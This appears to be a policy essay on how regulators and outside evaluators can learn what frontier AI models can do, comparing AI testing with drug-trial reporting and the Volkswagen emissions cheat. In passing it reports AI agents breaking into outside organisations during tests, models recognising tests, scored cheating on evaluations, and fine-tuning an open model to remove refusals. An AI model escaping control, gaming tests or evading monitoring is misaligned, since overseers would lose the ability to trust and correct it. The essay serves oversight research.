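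It isn't clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about some AI products but may not answer it falsely, whereas requests to model developers under Article 91 are binding. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies must answer, but risk a fine for silence only after a second request.

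Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. These accounts do not show that the Commission asked for test scores, but the answers about external evaluators could help it judge how much to trust the scores it receives.

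In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

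Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and outsiders don't know what those replies contain.

The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. If the exemption is broad, a developer might also refuse to hand over capability results from models it has never released, and those results can be the most informative. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research depended partly on such results.

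The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the non-profit Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AISI had already tested the model, although it relies on voluntary agreements and cannot compel access. AISI had experienced testers and years of contact with the companies, which a new legal power doesn't provide.

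### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most serious risks from advanced models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audits. The other entries are based on the California and New York laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
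|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Broadly the same large developers | Large frontier developers |
| What about capabilities | A framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and a summary of the results with each new model | Much the same as California | A yearly independent audit concerned with catastrophic risk |
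| Who receives it | The public; the state's emergency office also gets summaries of risks from internal use | The public and a state oversight office | Auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developer |
| From when | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2028 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for publishing a false statement or omitting a required one. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for such companies. If a company with €20 billion in sales had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for one false statement would be at most $100,000 in California and up to €60 million in the EU. Bad publicity and employees who report wrongdoing probably deter companies more than the state fines do.

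California also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, including reporting a score that was too low because of weak elicitation. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, which they couldn't if the company had left the information out without marking a redaction. The company must also keep the full text for five years.

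Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outsider to check the developer's work. How much the audits reveal will depend on the auditors' access. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They propose having an independent arbiter settle disputes over access and allowing evaluators to conclude that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise a company could withhold an unfavourable result and still pass.

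Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data when he requested it, which hampered later audits.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months.

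### Reporting a result and producing one

A law that requires AI companies only to report existing test results would provide no new information about capabilities they haven't tested. For example, a company that has never tested whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon could truthfully answer that it has no results to report.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them. California's law is weaker. It requires a large developer to describe how it will assess catastrophic risks and then follow that description, so skipping a promised biology test would be a violation. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can promise an easy test.

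The EU's reference to the state of the art at least gives the AI Office a standard to apply. If a company's engineer could have doubled a score by using a harness that was standard in the field, the AI Office could argue that the company hadn't properly done the test. The Commission has not announced a decision on this point, so nobody yet knows whether that argument would succeed.

If developers must test their models, outsiders can learn more from a developer's silence, but only if they trust that the tests took place. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the Act's most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

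### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to an advanced model before its release, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the non-profit's lawsuit over the framework. Selected "trusted partners" would also get the model early. The framework covers only closed models, so it excludes the models that outsiders can most easily test for themselves.

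A company that declines voluntary testing breaks no law. Still, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this may feel that it can't safely refuse a voluntary test. But export controls only restrict who may use a model, and they don't require the company to give the government test results.

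At about the same time, CAISI, which had been the government's main testing body, lost some of its freedom to publish. In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

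In July CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, on Kimi K3, so the halt either ended or had exceptions. Both are Chinese models, and the reports include American models only for comparison. The reports don't show whether CAISI is free to publish a worrying result about an American model it tested before release.

### The dispute over the testing rules

Around 1 August, the White House completed its framework for reviewing AI before release, but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and sued on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

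The 30 records are the seven-page framework itself, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early. The government says it derived the messages from confidential customer lists.

The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The case for secrecy is strong for some results. A report that a model can break into a particular type of system, with the prompts that worked, would help an attacker. A foreign intelligence service could use even a bare score to decide which model to steal. Some tests also use classified material, and developers may share more information if they trust that competitors won't see it.

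The same reasons less clearly justify keeping the rules of the process secret. Protect Democracy says the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are advanced enough to qualify. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying that the government wouldn't necessarily share even unclassified material with everyone, and didn't claim that everything was classified. But the government now relies partly on an exemption for classified material to withhold the framework's text. Outsiders can't tell whether it classified the text properly.

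Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, also argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the public shouldn't simply trust the administration to review models fairly, because it has used its power to reward and punish particular companies, including AI companies. With published rules, a developer or a journalist could at least check whether the government had treated two similar models alike.

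Even if Protect Democracy wins, it won't learn how any model performed, because it didn't ask for test results. It might learn what kinds of tests the government runs and how long they take. A list of the models reviewed, with dates, would add more information, and it is hard to see how that could help an attacker.

### When the government knows and the public doesn't

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. An unnamed official later told AP that the model had identified certain weaknesses in highly sensitive government computers within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

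The two accounts describe very different abilities. Finding a weakness can be the first step of an attack, but breaking in requires the model to turn that weakness into a working exploit. Officials with the test records presumably know which account is closer to the truth, but a hospital deciding how urgently to repair its systems has only a senator's remark and an anonymous correction to go on.

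European results could stay hidden in a similar way. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and the only information bearing on capability that developers must publish is a summary of training data. Under the Code of Practice, they send the AI Office a full safety report on each systemic-risk model but publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral, for example, published no dangerous-capability tests for Large 3. If the model counts as a systemic risk, the AI Office may have results that the Future of Life Institute's survey couldn't have found.

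A government can act on a finding without publishing it, for example by warning the owners of vulnerable systems or pressing a developer to strengthen its filters. But other evaluators can't check their methods against a secret result, and voters can't judge whether officials responded sensibly. Britain's AISI has published useful findings about hacking without giving away the details of an attack.

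### Demanding documents and running tests

A government that wants to know what a model can do learns different things from the company's documents and from its own tests:

| What the government wants to know | From the company's documents | From its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Results the company already has | Scores, settings and failed runs, if the company answers fully | A second result to compare with the first |
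| An ability the company never tested | Only that there was no test | A new result, if the elicitation is good enough |
| The best way to elicit an ability | Written methods, and the harness if the company supplies it | What the testers discover in the time they have |
| Hazardous subjects in the training data | A description, and perhaps the proportions | Very little |
| Rare successes in ordinary use | Logs, as far as the company has kept them | Little, without a very large number of attempts |

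Documents are easy to request and cover things that no outside test could reach. Their main weakness is that regulators can't tell whether a missing file was withheld or never existed. The AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers, which helps because an employee may know about a test that the company left out of its answer. Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for interviews with staff, but Mondaq notes that the AI Office can interview people when it inspects certain AI products, including those that a company builds on its own model. It might use those interviews to ask engineers which harness they use.

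A government is more likely to learn of a dangerous ability if it can both demand a company's documents and run its own tests. Suppose a model has such an ability, the company's tests had a 60% chance of finding it, and the company would have a 90% chance of fully reporting what it found. A demand for documents would then reveal the ability 54% of the time. If the government's own test had an independent 30% chance of finding it, using both powers would reveal it about 68% of the time. If the documents also included a harness that raised the government's detection rate to 60%, the combined rate would rise to about 82%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both sets of testers are likely to miss an ability that is hard to elicit.

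Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office may test a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. When it investigates a systemic risk, it can test before requesting information. A company that doesn't know what those tests found takes a greater risk if it leaves a bad result out of its answer.

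## Drug trials and car emissions, where withheld results later came out

Readers can't confirm that an AI developer has published all its capability tests, so they can't measure how much any missing ones would change their view of what the model can do. With antidepressants and Volkswagen's diesel cars, outsiders eventually learned what the companies had known and could compare it with what they themselves had believed. The antidepressant results came from a regulator's files, and researchers discovered the emissions problem by driving the cars.

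### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

An American drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. It registers its trials with the FDA, states in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome, and later submits the results and raw data. But doctors mostly see only what appears in medical journals.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

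The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared as if they were positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. Journal readers would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

All 11 misleading articles highlighted a favourable result on a measure other than the one the company had named in advance. Nine left out the original measure.

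Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, the difference in average score between patients on the drug and those on a placebo, divided by the spread of scores. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published results overstated the benefit by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

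According to the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and favourable reporting of the published trials accounts for the other 0.04. Finding the missing trials would have corrected only a little over half of the error.

Each drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals were partly right. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the negative trials or journals had rejected them. A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely unpublished. Another 23 had appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and those articles gave the individual result on the original question for just 22% of the 23.

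### Why the files were needed

Outsiders could hardly have found this error by running their own trials. A typical trial in the sample had about 150 patients, which gives a margin of error of about 0.32 on the effect size. If a drug's true effect were 0.31, a trial that size could show anything from no effect to a more than medium one. Researchers would need about 1,500 patients, half of them taking a placebo, to measure one drug's effect to within 0.1. They would need about 18,000 for all 12 drugs, more than took part in the 74 original trials.

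Studying the published articles more closely wouldn't have been enough either. Statisticians have many tests for selective reporting, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect it or rule it out.

The US government opened a public register of trials in 2000, and leading journals began to require registration in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

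| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported as such | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Overstatement | 32% | 21% |

The improvement was uneven. For the two newest drugs, the follow-up found no selective reporting. For another drug, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones. The remaining overstatement is also uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

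The follow-up's list of trials suggests that registration helped. It gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published. This fits the earlier argument that a public list of an AI developer's tests would be useful even without the scores. But only eight trials lacked a number, and lawsuits and bad publicity may also have made companies more open. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, though they note that the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

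### Three diesel cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. Researchers had found diesels on European roads emitting four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT paid West Virginia University to test diesels sold in the United States, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

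Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe the tests in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The team got two cars from rental agencies and the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had prepared them. It checked each car for faults, fitted it with a portable exhaust analyser, and drove it on five routes: a motorway, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's certification laboratory also put two of the cars through the official test, in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers.

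The report didn't name the cars, but Carder and colleagues later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The limit was about 0.044 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
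| BMW | No result | At or below the limit on four routes, about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the team had compared its portable analyser with the laboratory's instruments. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. However, it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a test done only under those conditions would have missed the excess emissions.

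Government checks had missed the problem because they relied on laboratory tests. Even the checks on cars that had been in use for years took place on rollers, and no American rule required road measurements for passenger cars. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It switched the emission controls fully on only during a test. The researchers could get round the software without knowing about it, by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

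The measurements alone couldn't prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW's result shows that a car can greatly exceed the limit in conditions the official test doesn't cover. Thompson and colleagues also found that the Jetta's emissions rose by 19% to 90% while it was cleaning its soot filter. That increase is far too small to explain emissions of 15 times the limit, but there could have been other technical causes. They warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

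### What Volkswagen's admission added

The university's findings led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. It did not admit using the software until September 2015, after the agencies had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. This was more than two years after the road tests.

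The university had tested two Volkswagens, but the admission showed that the problem was much wider, and the total eventually reached about 590,000 vehicles. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also describes a second accusation, in November 2015, about larger engines in cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen then told the agency that all its American diesels with those engines had contained such software since 2009. Outside testers could have discovered this too, but would have had to find and drive cars from every year.

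Investigators also learned why the software existed, which they couldn't have learned by measuring exhaust. According to the Justice Department, engineers began designing the engine in 2006 and concluded that they couldn't meet the new limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the test.

A request for documents would probably have achieved much less without the road tests. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to misleading regulators and to obstructing justice by destroying documents. The road results gave the agencies a specific discrepancy that the company had to explain. AI regulators could likewise first get a model to do something its developer had reported it couldn't do, then demand the records of the developer's own test.

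### Retesting an AI model

A hacking test is much closer in cost to a road test than to a drug trial. The West Virginia project received about $69,000, and some AI tests cost much less to repeat. Going by AISI's cost estimate, ten full attempts at its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost less than $1,000, excluding staff and the work of building the network.

The comparison with cars fails for tests of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, because those tests need human subjects, as drug trials do. Testers also have less access to a closed AI model than the researchers had to the rented Jetta, which had the same engine and software as any other Jetta and let them measure everything that came out of its exhaust. A tester who pays for a closed model gets it with filters that can block the ability being tested.

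Car testers also had an agreed unit and a legal limit, so Volkswagen couldn't easily dispute the significance of emissions 35 times the limit. By contrast, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and the AI laws described earlier set no limit on time horizons. A developer can therefore accept an outside result and still dispute its importance.

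Having an agreed emissions test didn't prevent Volkswagen from cheating to pass it. Manufacturers can design products to pass a fixed, public test, which is a good reason for AI evaluators to keep some tests private and change them regularly.

The FDA's system is easier to copy. Before running a test, an AI developer could tell a regulator which harness it would use, how many attempts it would allow and how it would score them. It couldn't then quietly switch to a more reassuring measure, as happened in the 11 misleading drug articles. But a developer may test many checkpoints of one model, so the rules would have to specify which tests need registering. Registration also wouldn't make up for weak elicitation, a problem that didn't arise with the FDA's files because the drug companies had run proper trials.

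Nor can anyone apply the 32% figure to dangerous abilities in AI, which developers have more reason to understate than to exaggerate.

### Late corrections and different conditions

The drugs in the 2008 study had been on the market for more than 11 years on average, but the correction was still useful because a drug's chemistry doesn't change. Cars also last for years, and the EPA was still approving repairs to Volkswagen's diesels in 2018. By contrast, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about six months of 2026. If an investigation of an AI model took as long as the one into Volkswagen, its findings would describe a model that few people still used.

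Late findings would still have some value. If a developer's old files showed that it had regularly left out its most worrying results, readers would know to distrust its next report. Findings about a model whose weights were released could also stay relevant for years, because people can keep using the same version.

Volkswagen's cars performed at their best in the laboratory, and the researchers wanted to know how they performed in normal use. The biggest difference is that evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know the best a model can do. If they copied the road tests literally and used a model as customers do, they could easily miss what a skilled attacker would get from it. Models may also recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

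Turner and colleagues distinguish how well a drug works in trials from how well it works in the real world, and the FDA's files corrected only estimates of the first. Similarly, an AI developer's complete test records could show exactly how a model did on a simulated company network and still leave regulators unsure how it would do against a real one.

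## How the gap varies with the form of release and the kind of capability

How much of an AI model outsiders can test depends on how the developer releases it. Developers publish the weights of some models, sell access to others over the internet, offer some only to vetted customers, and keep some for their own staff.

| Form of release | What an outsider can test | What only the developer can supply | Whether the answer can change after release |
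|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro | The model itself, with any harness, further training and a view of its internals | Training data, internal test results and unpublished versions | The weights stay the same, but other people can retrain them and build better tools. The developer can't recall them |
| Public interface, such as Fable 5.2 | The product, with its filters on and within account limits | A version without safeguards, usage logs and its own elicitation methods | Yes. The developer can change the model, filters or tools at any time |
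| Restricted access, such as Mythos 5.2 | Vetted customers can test a less filtered product. Others can test nothing | Access itself, and everything listed for a public interface | Yes. The developer can also admit or remove customers |
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the developer invites an evaluator in | Nearly everything | Yes, with each new checkpoint |

A model's form of release can change. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, so their findings may understate what people could do with the model once they could retrain it.

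### Retraining an open model

OpenAI had to estimate the effect of retraining in August 2025, before it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff did this by trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

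They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

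The biology training raised scores a lot on some tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' 20% or so. An outsider who tested only the ordinary version would have learned nothing about what it knew. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

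The hacking training achieved little. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

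OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" danger level in both fields, and OpenAI released the weights. This was a much better test than checking whether the ordinary version refuses, but it still gave only a lower bound on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers' tools will also improve. In the password-lock experiments, training on a weak model's answers often failed to bring out a hidden ability, so someone retraining gpt-oss in 2027 might do better by having a stronger model write the examples.

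Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, and found that on most of the biology tests at least one of them scored at or near its level. They didn't retrain the other models, so if anything the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added. But they warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could still end with a very dangerous model.

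Outsiders can repeat the exercise because they have the same weights, though not OpenAI's private data. They would have more trouble finding out whether it mattered that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues studied this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. After they removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology. Only OpenAI could have made this comparison, which is imperfect because the models differed in other ways.

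### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Software and hacking are the easiest abilities for outsiders to measure, because a program can check whether code works or whether the model has found a hidden piece of text. No program can check whether a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

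The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the results fit anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so they don't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By my calculation, a trial would need about 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

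The partial results slightly favour the models. More of the people who had them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

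The trial also measured how well beginners use AI, and they may get far less from the models than the models could offer. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to get more out of a model, or wait for someone to build better tools. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves.

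In an account published by METR (2026), one of the researchers says the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session, so it described models that developers had already begun to replace. Finding people who could run such a trial was a bigger obstacle than cost. LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions, cost $2.9 million to develop, but testers can reuse the questions on each new model, which they can't do with a trial.

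### Arguing with thousands of people

Persuasion tests also need human participants, but for minutes instead of weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by AISI, the University of Oxford and others, with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers first published the results in June and later added a follow-up.

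In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI models moved opinions about 13 points towards the proposal. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, moved them 8 points, professional fundraisers 7 and ordinary people 5.

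The models' advantage over human debaters depended on writing longer messages faster. They answered almost instantly, with messages of about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. An evaluator whose chat window allowed only short messages would have missed most of it.

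The fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect on donations. In the opinion experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

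The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy discussion, which is more attention than most people will give a political chatbot. The experiments therefore show more about what the models can do than about how much they will sway an election. Hackenburg and colleagues don't give a total cost, but at the £12 an hour they paid participants, the conversations alone would have cost about £50,000, not counting the human persuaders' pay, the prizes and the staff.

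The public could already use the models in these experiments, so evaluators can run this kind of test with little help from the developer. They would need more help to measure deception, because a public model may refuse to attempt it. Anthropic's own manipulation test used a version of the model without refusals, but the people that version tried to influence were simulated. A better test would use the same version with real participants, who would have to agree to take part and be told the truth afterwards.

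### Research inside the company

A model's effect on AI research depends partly on things outside the model, such as the developer's computers, private code, staff and unreleased models. Outsiders can give a model short research tasks, but they can't tell from the results how much the model speeds up a whole company. Measuring that takes evidence from inside the company, such as Anthropic's staff survey or METR's later assessment. Even a precise measurement would apply mainly to that company. A laboratory with the same model and a tenth of the computing power might gain much less, because its researchers would still be waiting for experiments to finish.

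| Ability | How testers measure it | Known cost | Known time | What they most need from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and hacking | A program checks the result | Under $1,000 for ten attempts at one simulated attack, excluding staff and the work of building it | One to three weeks after release, for the government tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | A version without filters, for closed models |
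| Help with biology | Beginners try laboratory tasks with and without the model | $1.9 million | More than a year, with results six months after the last session | A version without filters, for closed models |
| Persuasion | People give their opinions before and after a conversation | About £50,000 for participants' conversation time; no total published | Seven months for four experiments | Little for open argument; a version without refusals for deception |
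| Research automation | Evaluators study work inside the company | None published | About three months for METR's assessment | Internal data, staff and unreleased models |

The delay matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, whatever the release dates. Evaluators could use the results to judge how far to trust the quicker tests they run on each new model. If a trial showed that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, the developer could tighten its filters. It couldn't do that for an open-weight model, because people would already have copied the weights.

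Biology and open weights are therefore an especially bad combination. Outsiders can test the model freely, but the most convincing test finishes too late to stop the release. Trials of closed models could give some warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. In hacking, the best open models were about four to seven months behind in July 2026. If the lag in biology is similar, a trial that takes a year won't give enough warning.

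### How people use a model

An evaluator who knew exactly what a model can do still wouldn't know what people do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude to help run its attacks. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products couldn't. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many of them in Ukraine.

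An outside tester might have discovered that Claude could rewrite malware in this way, but no test could have shown that this group was doing it, whom it was attacking or how much of the work it left to the model. Security companies see part of such an operation from the victims' side, and in July Microsoft had described how the group attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. But these companies usually can't tell from malware on a victim's phone which model helped write it, whereas the company that runs the model has the prompts and answers.

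Records of misuse are equally poor evidence of capability. Only one case in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, and the rest involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That one case was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The absence of hacking cases involving Fable and Mythos is a poor guide to how well they can hack, since their safeguards may have stopped attackers and the public could use Fable for less than three months of the period the report covers.

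Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. For a broader picture, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The most common use was making attack tools, such as malware, which involved 67.3% of the accounts, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

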